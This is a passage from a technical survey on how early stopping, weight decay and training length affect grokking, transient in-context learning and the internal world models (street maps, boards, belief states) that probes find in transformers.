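In the example, this penalty is 0.095 for s = 0.01 but only 0.00003 for s = 1. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the result to any schedule of learning rates. The difference in shape has a limited effect on error. Ali and colleagues prove that, with infinitesimally small steps, the expected squared error in the weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge regression.

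Early stopping resembles L2 regularisation less closely under cross-entropy, the loss used for next-token prediction, than under squared error. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model that sorts examples into two classes. With enough weights, the model can classify every training example correctly, and from then on larger weights can always lower the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, and the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 even when the labels are noisy. Stopping at the right time prevents this. For smooth, convex losses in general, the paper proves that the early-stopped and L2-penalised weights differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees, bounds that allow quite different solutions.

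Their result is also the best argument for stopping early, because a model trained to convergence on noisy labels can have arbitrarily bad probabilities. The argument is weaker for a sequence model that sees each example once, because it has little opportunity to fit the noise.

### Where the resemblance fails

In the linear model there is one best solution, and each weight moves straight towards it from zero. Stopping sooner therefore always leaves smaller weights. A network that groks behaves differently, as the training history in Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, shows. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1, and found three phases:

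| Epochs | What happened inside the network | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorised the training examples | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circuit for modular addition formed | High and flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorised answers | Fell suddenly |

In the middle phase, training loss and test loss both stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network built the structure it needed. Early stopping with a patience of 1,000 epochs would probably have ended the run during this phase. The sum of the squared weights also fell throughout this phase, and fell sharply in the next, so stopping early would have left the network with larger weights, whereas an L2 penalty makes weights smaller.

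Weight decay and early stopping favour the same solution only when the one that is quick to learn also needs only small weights. Here, memorising was quick but needed large weights. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without some form of regularisation, but the regulariser also needed time to work. The delay varies widely between set-ups. In a run described in *ExPLAIND* (2025), training accuracy was nearly perfect by about step 800, and test accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939.

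How much early stopping affects a world model depends on the amount of training data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough examples, test loss fell along with training loss instead of long after it. Training on Othello-GPT's large synthetic dataset therefore probably involves no such delay, but training on its smaller championship dataset might.

A model with near-perfect validation accuracy may not have finished learning. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers to turn English statements into questions. For "The dog can sleep", the model can simply move the first auxiliary verb to the front. For "The dog that has barked can sleep", it has to move the main clause's auxiliary, "can", which requires recognising the sentence's structure. Both rules fitted the training and validation data. Earlier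 researchers had stopped training when validation accuracy levelled off and concluded that ordinary transformers fail to learn the structural rule.

Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps instead. Average accuracy on sentences that separate the two rules rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to close to 90% by the end. On a second task, putting verbs into the right form, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. The same delay appeared when models predicted closing brackets in nested strings. This task is closer to a world-model test because the model must track which brackets are still open.

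In modular arithmetic, validation loss eventually drops if training continues long enough, but in these experiments validation accuracy was already at its ceiling, so it could not be used to detect further learning. Even with longer training, the shallowest and deepest networks seldom learned the structural rule. Small weights do not obviously explain the delay, because the weights kept growing in all the models. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) emphasises the training data more than the architecture or the objective.

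### The order in which a taxi model learns Manhattan

Beckmann and colleagues trained the narrower taxi model on random walks for 300,000 steps and tested it at twelve checkpoints to find out what an early-stopped world model lacks. One pass through the data takes about 72,000 steps. The table shows six of the checkpoints.

| Step | Full set of legal turns correct | Error in direction to destination | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where position edits work in over half the scenes | Long test rides that stay on real streets | Success with extreme detours |
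|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 78° | 0.4% | 12.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 33° | 3.8% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 25° | 8.8% | 32.6% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19° | 71.1% | 53.1% | 48.5% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19° | 97.6% | 66.7% | 87.0% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18° | 99.6% | 88.1% | 95.0% | 77.0% |

At step 1,500, about 2% of the way through the first pass, the averaged activations for most intersections already gave the right set of legal turns, and the direction to the destination was nearly as accurate as it ever became. But only 8.8% of intersections could be told apart reliably, and almost every long ride left the street network.

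The network seems to have sorted intersections into groups with the same legal turns before it distinguished the members of each group. The share of intersections whose internal direction was closest to their own group's average rose from 63% at step 700 to 98% at step 10,000, then fell to 89% as the directions for individual intersections moved apart. A network stopped in this period has a coarse map that barely distinguishes intersections with the same legal turns.

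The linear model would predict this order. There are only about a hundred groups but thousands of intersections, so the network sees far more examples of each group than of each intersection. Knowing the group is also enough to avoid illegal turns at the current corner, while knowing the exact intersection mostly helps later. But the linear model is only an analogy for a 48-layer transformer, and nobody has measured the relevant curvatures in this network.

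The model learned to use the map even later. Between steps 45,000 and 300,000, the share of intersections that could be decoded reliably rose by only two percentage points, but the share where position edits worked rose by 21 points and the success rate on detours rose by 17.5. Someone who checked only the position probe would have thought the model had finished learning before the end of the first pass.

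These results come from one run, tested at layers chosen from the finished model. The broad order would probably hold in another run, because the model's turns were almost always legal while most intersections were still hard to decode, but the exact timing could easily differ.

The original taxi study trained its random-walks model for only one epoch, which Teoh and colleagues found was generally too little for their own models to converge. The original model's scores for extreme detours (63.1%) and long rides (91.5%) fall between those of the narrower model at steps 45,000 and 300,000. Some of the failures that seemed to show an incoherent map may therefore have come from stopping too soon. However, the original model was also much wider, and no one appears to have published results for it after more training.

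### Belief states and program states

The loss looks like a more reliable guide in the belief-state experiments. Shai and colleagues compared each network's validation loss, divided by the best possible loss, with the error of a linear regression that predicts the beliefs from the network's activations. The error fell as the loss approached its optimum, both for Mess3 and for RRXOR, which is the harder test.

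However, these sources are very simple, and the networks came close to the best possible loss. The comparison also tracks two quantities that both improve with training, so it doesn't show that two networks trained differently to the same loss would have equally accurate beliefs.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) found a much weaker link between the loss and the internal state. Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around an 8 × 8 grid and picks up or puts down markers. Each training example contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after the program ran, followed by the program. The model never saw the grids in between. Jin and Rinard saved a checkpoint every 4,000 steps, about 5% of the run, and trained new probes to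 read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle.

Training went through three stages:

- For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, and only about 10% were correct.
- From 50% to 75% of the way through, its programs became much more varied, and the share of correct ones rose to 25%.
- In the last quarter, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to 92.4%, and the probes steadily became more accurate.

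Stopping three quarters of the way through training would have left a model that wrote plausible programs but had little usable information about what they did. In the last quarter, accuracy on the task more than tripled, but the loss showed little sign of the change, because perplexity on the reference programs improved at the same rate as in the stage before. That perplexity had also plateaued from about 20% of the way through training until the halfway point, so a patience rule based on it could have stopped the run while 90% of the model's programs were still wrong. Perplexity over all tokens, including the grids, kept improving, so a rule based on that would probably have let the run continue.

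Early probe scores can mislead studies that compare checkpoints. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote the same program for every example, which consisted of nine commands to pick up a marker. The robot never moved, so a probe could do well by learning almost nothing. The scores were erratic during this stage, reached their lowest point once the programs became varied, and then rose steadily. A researcher who compared only these first two stages might have concluded that training was destroying the model's representation of the robot.

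At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2% and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3%. Much of the information was therefore not in linear form. To check that the probes weren't working out the robot's state themselves from a record of the commands, Jin and Rinard trained other probes on altered meanings for the same commands. These probes were less accurate, which suggests that the model had computed at least part of the true state. Jin and Rinard did not test whether editing that state changes the program the model writes.

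### Games and ordinary text

No published study seems to have tracked how the internal board of an Othello or chess sequence model changes across checkpoints. Hazineh and colleagues measured how often their Othello networks chose legal moves during training, but fitted probes only to the finished networks. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) varied the amount of data instead, and found that transformers track the pieces accurately only when trained on enough games. Training on more data often means training for more steps, but a model that sees a small dataset many times may never learn what a model trained on new games learns.

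The nearest evidence from chess comes from AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. Nanda and colleagues cite a study in which AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and rediscovered human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000. But AlphaZero receives the board as input, so we can't infer from this timing when a model trained on lists of moves would start to represent the board.

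Pythia and other open families of language models include saved checkpoints from throughout training, so the same measurements are possible for them. But evidence about belief states in more natural text comes mainly from finished models. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) made text depend on a hidden variable with eight states, trained a model on it and recovered a noisy version of the ideal beliefs with a linear regression. A control model trained on text where the eight states appeared equally often scored only about 0.08 lower in R², so most of the result came from recognising the current state rather than from having learned which state tends to follow which. If the linear account applies, the model would learn those transitions relatively late, but testing this would require checkpoints from during training.

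*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found beliefs about a hidden process in the activations of Qwen3.5-9B, although the model's outputs matched those of a simpler process. The beliefs developed within a single prompt, so the finding concerns how a trained model uses its context, not the order in which models learn during training. Still, it shows that a language model can represent more than its output quality suggests, just as it can represent less than its next-token accuracy suggests.

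### Why validation loss can miss the world model

Validation data usually come from the same source as the training data. In the taxi experiments, the validation rides are much like the training rides and include few of the long or disrupted routes that expose a poor map. All four of Teoh and colleagues' taxi models could therefore pass the next-token test and still differ in how well they handled detours.

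The validation loss is more sensitive than this accuracy score because it also measures confidence, but averaging can hide rare errors. Suppose that confusion between similar corners matters on one turn in a thousand and adds 2 to the loss on that turn. The average loss rises by only 0.002, which a trainer could easily dismiss as noise. But a route of 85 turns has about an 8% chance of including at least one such turn.

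A third problem is that the loss can stay flat while a network builds a structure that lowers it only later, as in modular addition. Waiting longer before stopping helps with this problem, but not with validation data that contain no cases separating a good world model from a shortcut.

Training for longer may not fix this. Vafa and colleagues trained their shortest-paths taxi model until it overfitted and kept the checkpoint with the best validation loss. Only 12.7% of its intersections could be decoded reliably, but a later checkpoint might have been no better. The model for noisy shortest paths did little better after much more training, so the choice of routes probably limited both models more than the stopping rule did.

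### A stopping rule that includes the world model

A better stopping rule would keep the validation loss and add tests of the world model. For a taxi or game model, three tests would cover most of what needs checking: how many states a newly fitted probe can decode reliably, how often edits to the represented state change the predictions correctly, and how well the model handles detours. The number of reliably decoded states is a better measure than average accuracy because it exposes rare failures. At step 1,500 of Beckmann and colleagues' run, 43.5% of intersections could be decoded at least half the time, but only 8.8% at least nine times in ten.

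Patience should also grow with the length of the run, since late features can take many times longer to learn than early ones. If M_i(t) is the score on test i after t steps, training could stop when the validation loss has levelled off and

$$M_i(t) - M_i(t/2) < \delta_i \quad \text{for every test } i$$

Here δ_i is the smallest improvement that counts as real. With 1,000 detour trips and a success rate of 77%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a δ_i of two or three points would be sensible.

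Applying this to Beckmann and colleagues' checkpoints, with a δ of two points, shows why no single test is enough. A rule based only on legal turns would have stopped training by step 10,000, when the model completed 29% of its detours. A rule based only on decoded intersections would have continued to step 110,000, when position edits worked at 77.9% of intersections, ten points below their final level. A rule based only on the edits would also have stopped at step 10,000, because their score dipped from 57.9% to 53.1% between steps 5,000 and 10,000, even though the share of intersections decoded reliably rose from 40.4% to 71.1%. The combined rule would still have been running at step 300,000, based on the edit scores.

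The rule needs data with a known state. For a language model, that means text where a program can compute the state, such as chess games and simple code, and progress there may not match progress on other text. As with the choice of layer, the rule also needs separate data for choosing the checkpoint and reporting the result.

Tests based on a network's exact mechanism are harder to use in a first run. Nanda and colleagues detected the addition circuit before the test loss fell. They measured how well the network did with only the frequencies that the finished network used, but they learned which frequencies those were by analysing the network after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as the usual procedure, in which researchers derive such measures from the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A trainer could develop a measure on a small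 pilot run and use it on a larger one, provided the two networks learn the same mechanism.

No stopping rule can guarantee that a model wouldn't change suddenly with more training. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when such a change would come, even for a task they understood completely. The safest practice is to continue at least one run well past the point where every test has levelled off, and to keep its earlier checkpoints in case the extra training removes something the model had learned.

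## Structure that disappears when training continues

Keeping old checkpoints is worthwhile only if a network can lose something it has learned. In ungrokking, this happens only after a switch to a smaller dataset. Some networks also lose an ability while they train on the same data and their training loss keeps falling, an effect known as transience. The best-studied case is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt. In-context learning is a prediction strategy, not a world model, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about whether networks lose internal models of boards or street maps.

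### In-context learning that came and went

Suppose a prompt shows several handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one more character whose label the network has to predict. The network can copy the label of a similar character in the prompt (in-context learning) or recall the label that always went with that character in training (in-weights learning). Only in-context learning still works when the labels differ from those in training.

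Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first full demonstration of transience in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences in which both strategies gave the right answer. The standard dataset had 1,600 characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Every sequence contained eight labelled drawings, three of them showing the same character as the query. Each character kept its label throughout training.

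The researchers tested each strategy separately. To test in-context learning, they randomly relabelled two characters as 0 and 1 in each sequence, so memorised labels were useless and guessing would give 50% accuracy. To test in-weights learning, they left the queried character out of the prompt, so the network could rely only on labels it had memorised.

Earlier researchers had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak with these settings. They had seen it fade only when some training prompts lacked the answer, so the network had to rely on memory anyway. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps, with the answer in every prompt. In-context accuracy rose, peaked and then faded, while in-weights accuracy slowly grew and the training loss kept falling. There were too many possible sequences for any network to complete even one pass through them,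 but the same drawings and labels recurred, so a network could memorise them.

Memorising replaced the general strategy, roughly the reverse of grokking, even though the general strategy could still solve the whole training task. Singh and colleagues suspect that attention never matches two different drawings perfectly, so memorising the labels can eventually give a slightly lower loss.

### What delayed the fading

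Making the network deeper had no consistent effect, and an 18-layer network reached a lower peak than a 12-layer one. With the total fixed at 256,000 drawings, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 each. The larger set of characters may have helped because each character appeared less often and was harder to memorise.

Skewed data also delayed the fading, up to a point. Singh and colleagues made the frequency of the character with rank x proportional to

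$$x^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 1, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the most common one. In-context learning then peaked much later and declined slowly. With α = 2, in-context learning never appeared. The most common character then makes up about 61% of the draws, so a model can label most of them correctly by memorising a few labels. Ordinary language has a large vocabulary and moderately skewed word frequencies, which may explain why nobody had reported this kind of fading in large language models.

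The most effective remedy was an L2 penalty on the network's weights. As its strength rose towards 0.0001, in-context learning declined more slowly, until it seemed not to decline at all during the runs. In-weights learning faded instead. Singh and colleagues conclude that the in-context solution needs smaller weights than the in-weights one. With penalties above 0.0001, in-context learning became transient again and in-weights learning never developed, so the penalty was probably too strong for either.

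### A model in which the penalty causes the fading

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Their prompts contained 100 random vectors, each labelled +1 or −1, followed by a copy of one of them without its label. A one-layer transformer learned to find the match and copy its label. It later lost this ability when Nguyen and Reddy penalised its attention head more heavily than its feed-forward network.

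To explain this, they built a minimal model with two independent parts. An attention head copies the label from the prompt with strength w, and a feed-forward network memorises the labels. The two parts add their scores. Once attention reliably finds the match, the score for the right label is w + φ, where φ is the contribution from memory. The cross-entropy loss for one item is then

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(w+\varphi)}\big) \approx e^{-\varphi}\,e^{-w}$$

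The approximation holds when the score is large. Let c be the average of e^(−φ) over all the items in the dataset. It starts near 1 and falls as the feed-forward network memorises more. With an L2 penalty of strength λ on w alone, the loss becomes

$$L \approx c\,e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

and gradient descent changes w at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = c\,e^{-w} - \lambda w$$

The first term strengthens copying for as long as copying still improves the predictions, and the second weakens it. If λ is zero, nothing ever reduces w, so in-context learning does not fade. Otherwise, w settles where the two terms are equal:

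$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{c}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = W\!\left(\frac{c}{\lambda}\right)$$

W is the Lambert function, the solution of the equation on the left. The table shows what happens as memory improves, with λ = 0.001. The last column gives the probability of the right label for a new item, assuming memory contributes nothing.

| c | Strength of copying, w | Right label for a new item |
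|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 52% |

In-context learning fades when c has fallen to about the size of λ. c takes a long time to fall that far, because a network that already copies the right answers has little to gain from memorising them. But c fell below 0.00001 in Nguyen and Reddy's simulations, so even a weak penalty could eventually have this effect. In the one-layer transformer, stronger weight decay on the attention head made in-context learning start to fade sooner, and in some runs it never fully developed.

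### Why the same penalty can help or harm

The minimal model may reconcile the two studies. In-context learning lasts if c stays well above λ. Penalising the attention head raises λ, which weakens copying. Penalising the feed-forward network limits how confident predictions from memory can become, which keeps c high and preserves copying. Singh and colleagues penalised both, but memorising thousands of drawings probably takes larger weights than copying a label, so their penalty would have limited memorisation more than copying.

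Their experiments support this. In-context learning still faded when they applied weight decay only to the attention layers, but it faded less when they applied it only to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder. The effect of an L2 penalty therefore depends on which weights it shrinks and on how well the network can memorise the data. If the dataset is too large to memorise, c never becomes small, and an ordinary penalty on attention does little harm.

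Singh and colleagues' networks lost in-context learning even without a penalty. This cannot happen in the minimal model, because Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two parts share no weights, so memory can improve without damaging attention. In a full transformer, both strategies use the same layers. Singh and colleagues found that wider networks, which have more room for both, lost in-context learning more slowly.

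### Competing strategies with shared parts

Several of the same researchers later examined this competition in a much smaller transformer, with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*). Each prompt contained two labelled drawings and a query.

The strategy that replaced in-context learning relied on both memory and the prompt. The finished network had memorised which label belongs to each character, but it could use this only to select among the labels in the prompt. When the right label was in the prompt but next to an unrelated drawing, the network output it 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing, the network did barely better than chance.

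During the in-context phase, the first layer attaches information about each drawing to the label that follows it. The second layer then finds the label whose drawing resembles the query and copies it to the output. Later, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the drawing, so the second layer matches the query with a memorised label. The second layer hardly changes. When the researchers inserted its final weights into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost as they had with their original weights, except at the very start of training.

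The shared layer also helps in-context learning to appear. A new network learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had already lost in-context learning. A temporary ability can therefore arise partly because the network is building the components of its permanent strategy, and some of those components remain after the ability is gone.

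In this account, in-context learning disappears because matching different drawings is imperfect, so it should last when the prompt contains exactly the same drawing as the query. This prediction held in the small network and throughout a long run of a 12-layer one. By the same reasoning, an exact internal board should be more likely to survive further training than an approximate one, because memorised positions could not predict legal moves any better. Nobody appears to have tested this.

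### A general estimate that gives way to a precise one

A related experiment is more relevant to world models because each sequence has a hidden state. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 16 pairs (x, y). Each y was the product of x and a hidden vector t, plus noise. Each sequence used a single t from a fixed set of M vectors.

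A network can estimate t in two ways. Ridge regression assumes that t could be any vector drawn from a normal distribution, so it also works for vectors outside the set:

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

X and Y contain the pairs seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The memorising estimate averages the M known vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs well:

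$$\hat t_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m t_m, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m^\top x_j)^2\Big)$$

With 16 to 128 vectors, the networks' predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved towards those of the memorising estimate. With 362 or more, they approached those of ridge regression and stayed there. With 182 or 256, they ended up between the two.

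The memorising estimate is the best one for the training data, because t does come from that set. The networks that stopped approximating ridge regression therefore became more accurate about the world that produced their data and less accurate about any other. A test limited to the training distribution would have shown only the improvement. Carroll and colleagues compared the networks' predictions, not their activations, so it is unclear how the networks' internal estimates changed.

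They explain the switch with a result from Bayesian statistics. After n examples, each solution has an approximate cost of

$$n\,\ell + \kappa \log n$$

where ℓ is its loss and κ its complexity. A simple solution with a higher loss has the lower cost at first, but the loss term grows faster. Suppose that the memorising solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a complexity 20 higher. It becomes the cheaper one after about 20,000 examples. If its advantage in loss is only 0.001, this takes about 250,000 examples.

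Carroll and colleagues estimated the complexity of the networks at the end of training. As expected, it rose with M and exceeded that of ridge regression at about the values of M where the temporary phase appeared. Unexpectedly, it levelled off above M = 32. The theory predicts that every network with a finite M should eventually stop behaving like ridge regression, but those with an M of 362 or more did not. They may have lacked the capacity or the training time, or gradient descent may not follow the Bayesian rule.

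### Have boards, maps or belief states faded?

No published study appears to show a decoded board, map or belief state fading as a network trains longer on the same data. The most closely related measurements mostly show such structures lasting or improving.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks received only arbitrary codes for the cities, yet a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from the networks' activations. This internal map formed in roughly the first 15% of training and then barely changed, although the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

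Belief states have also become more accurate with training, as in Shai and colleagues' 2024 experiments. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer observed two hidden processes that influenced each other. By step 50,000, a linear probe could recover the beliefs about both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

A belief state can still change form as training continues. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens generated by five hidden processes at once. Separate beliefs about each process fit into 10 dimensions, while a belief about all their combinations needs 242. When the researchers replaced some tokens at random, the processes were no longer independent given the tokens, so separate beliefs lost some information. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few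 hundred steps. With enough noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions, forming a more faithful belief state and improving the networks' predictions. The networks were trained without weight decay, so the experiment does not show whether such a penalty would have prevented the expansion.

The main exception is the narrower taxi model's score on the causal test of streets, which fell late in training. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the model had come to rely more on past positions, not that it had lost its map.

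This is only modest evidence that world models do not fade as training continues. Few studies have tracked them across checkpoints, and those studies did not set out to recreate the conditions under which in-context learning faded. In those conditions, the network could memorise its data, and training continued long after it performed well.

### Damage from fine-tuning and editing

Fine-tuning continues training on new data, usually for a new task, and there is direct evidence that it damages maps. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean to a trained model's world. The fine-tuning data included some of the original questions to prevent forgetting. After fine-tuning on angles and compass directions, a probe fitted to the real cities located the invented ones fairly well. When the fine-tuning tasks included distances, the probe's errors were nearly ten times as large. The real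 cities remained easy to locate, so the network had kept its map but failed to extend it. A model that had the invented cities in its original training data placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the failure.

Changing a single fact can damage a model's whole internal map. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on facts about which of 2,048 entities are neighbours on a ring, and the model's activations also formed a ring. The researchers then replaced single facts by editing the weights directly. Some edits distorted or destroyed the whole ring, and the damage was greater when the edit moved an entity further from its original place. Edits to facts about the days of the week had similar effects in the language models Llama and Mamba. A direct edit is much more abrupt than ordinary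 training, but the result shows that a map can be fragile when thousands of facts depend on the same geometry.

Yang and Park (2026) found in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* that ordinary fine-tuning can also distort a map. They trained 278 transformers on city questions, varying only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each to calculate the angle between two lines that connect cities. Each fine-tuning question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. The median network answered 89% of new questions of this kind correctly, but accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. Weights tended to have changed more in networks that did worse on the mixed questions, with most of the extra change in the layers that carry the map. Yang and Park conclude that fine-tuning reshapes a poor map to fit the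 new task.

The clearest distortion occurred in networks whose original training data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These networks had formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on questions that linked the regions blended the maps but did not produce one correct combined map, and accuracy on mixed angle questions stayed at about 11%.

A different kind of regulariser can limit such changes. Yang and Park penalised changes to the internal representation during fine-tuning, rather than large weights. Networks with good maps could still learn the new task, but those with poor maps mostly could not. The penalty reduced forgetting of the original tasks in one network that generalised especially well, but made no difference in three others.

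## Regularisation and training length on a fixed compute budget

Training for longer completed the taxi model's map, and some auxiliary losses also seemed to help. A trainer with a fixed amount of compute has to give up something to pay for either. The main cost of training a transformer with N parameters on D tokens is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

arithmetic operations. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients. A model with 1 billion parameters trained at 20 tokens per parameter therefore costs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, and at 140 tokens per parameter about 8.4 × 10²⁰.

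### Model size against tokens

The larger budget could also pay for a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 53 billion tokens, which is again 20 tokens per parameter. To find out which choice gives the lower loss, researchers fit a formula to many training runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too few tokens. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, estimated α at 0.313 and β at 0.282. Because these are nearly equal, the best N and D grow at about the same rate when the compute budget increases, so their ratio hardly changes. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, and Bergsma and colleagues got 20.6 at the loss they targeted.

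Training at this ratio is called compute-optimal, and training well beyond it is called overtraining. Companies overtrain because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

The networks in world-model experiments vary widely in training tokens per parameter. Othello-GPT gets about 48 moves per parameter from one pass through its synthetic games. The original random-walks taxi model, whose dimensions imply about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on only 4.7 billion tokens, or about three per parameter. By the usual rule, which comes from web text and may not hold for street routes, it was far too large for its data. Consistent with the rule, a narrower taxi model that trained for longer left the streets less often. No published study appears to have varied the balance between model size and training tokens at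 a fixed compute budget and then probed for an internal board or map.

### The averaging time of AdamW

The effect of weight decay depends on how long the run is. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrote the AdamW update as a moving average:

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_{t-1} + \eta\lambda\,q_t, \qquad q_t = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

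With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step keeps a fraction 1 − ηλ of the old weights and adds a small multiple of the newest update. An update from k steps ago therefore counts in proportion to e^(−ηλk), and the weights are roughly an average of the updates over the last 1/(ηλ) steps. At η = 0.0003, that is about 33,000 steps for λ = 0.1 and about 3,300 for λ = 1.

This matters for anything that seldom comes up in training. Suppose data about one unusual street appear only every 10,000 steps, and nothing else reinforces the weights that store this information. By the next appearance, those weights have shrunk to about 74% of their size with λ = 0.1, but to only 5% with λ = 1. Bergsma and colleagues note that the moving average is a simplification, because each update also depends on the earlier weights.

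For a run of S steps, the averaging time as a share of the run is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda S}$$

Doubling either the length of the run or the weight decay λ halves the share of training that the final weights reflect. Wang and Aitchison trained image classifiers and a small language model for several passes over their data. They found that the best averaging time, measured in passes, stayed about the same as the dataset grew, so the best λ fell.

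Language models usually see their data only once. In that setting, Bergsma and colleagues found that the best share is not constant. It falls roughly with the square root of the tokens per parameter:

$$\tau_{\text{best}} \propto (D/N)^{-0.5}$$

With the same model and batch size, going from 20 to 140 tokens per parameter makes the run seven times as long and the best averaging time, as a share of the run, 2.6 times smaller. Measured in steps, the averaging time should then grow by a factor of 2.6, so λ should fall by the same factor. This rule minimises the prediction loss, but nobody has checked whether it also gives the best world model.

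### Learning-rate schedules and runs cut short

Trainers also change the learning rate during a run. After a short warmup, a cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually until the end, typically to 10% of its peak. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a final phase, often called the cooldown. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write this schedule as

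$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, t/T_{\text{warmup}} & t \le T_{\text{warmup}} \\ \eta_{\max} & T_{\text{warmup}} < t \le T_{\text{stable}} \\ \eta_{\max}\left[(1-\alpha)\dfrac{T-t}{T-T_{\text{stable}}} + \alpha\right] & T_{\text{stable}} < t \le T \end{cases}$$

where α is the fraction of the peak rate that remains at the end.

The one-weight model of early stopping shows why the cooldown helps. Each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient, so the weight keeps jumping around its best value. If the gradient noise has variance v, the jumping adds about ηv/4 to the average loss, where η is the learning rate. Cutting η to a tenth removes 90% of this extra loss once the jumping has shrunk to its new steady size.

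Real networks show the same drop. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), the loss of a 210-million-parameter model fell sharply as soon as the cooldown began and ended at about the same level as a well-tuned cosine run. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) derives a similar sudden drop from the theory of much simpler, convex problems.

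A run cut off before its cooldown is worse than a run of the same length that was planned to end there. The cosine schedule has the same problem, because it reaches its best loss only if its length matches the length of the run. An experiment that compares an intermediate checkpoint with the finished model therefore changes the amount of data, the learning rate and the weight decay, which weakens as the learning rate falls.

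The taxi and Karel checkpoints came from single long runs, so they may understate what a planned short run would have learned. A trainer can correct for this with fairly little extra compute by copying a checkpoint from the stable phase, giving the copy its own cooldown and testing the result. A cooldown lasting 20% of the run or less was enough to match the cosine schedule. Comparisons made before the cooldown can still be useful. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), the ranking of warmup lengths mostly stayed the same after the cooldown, though this result is for the loss of one model with 100 million parameters.

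### Weight decay at 20 and 140 tokens per parameter

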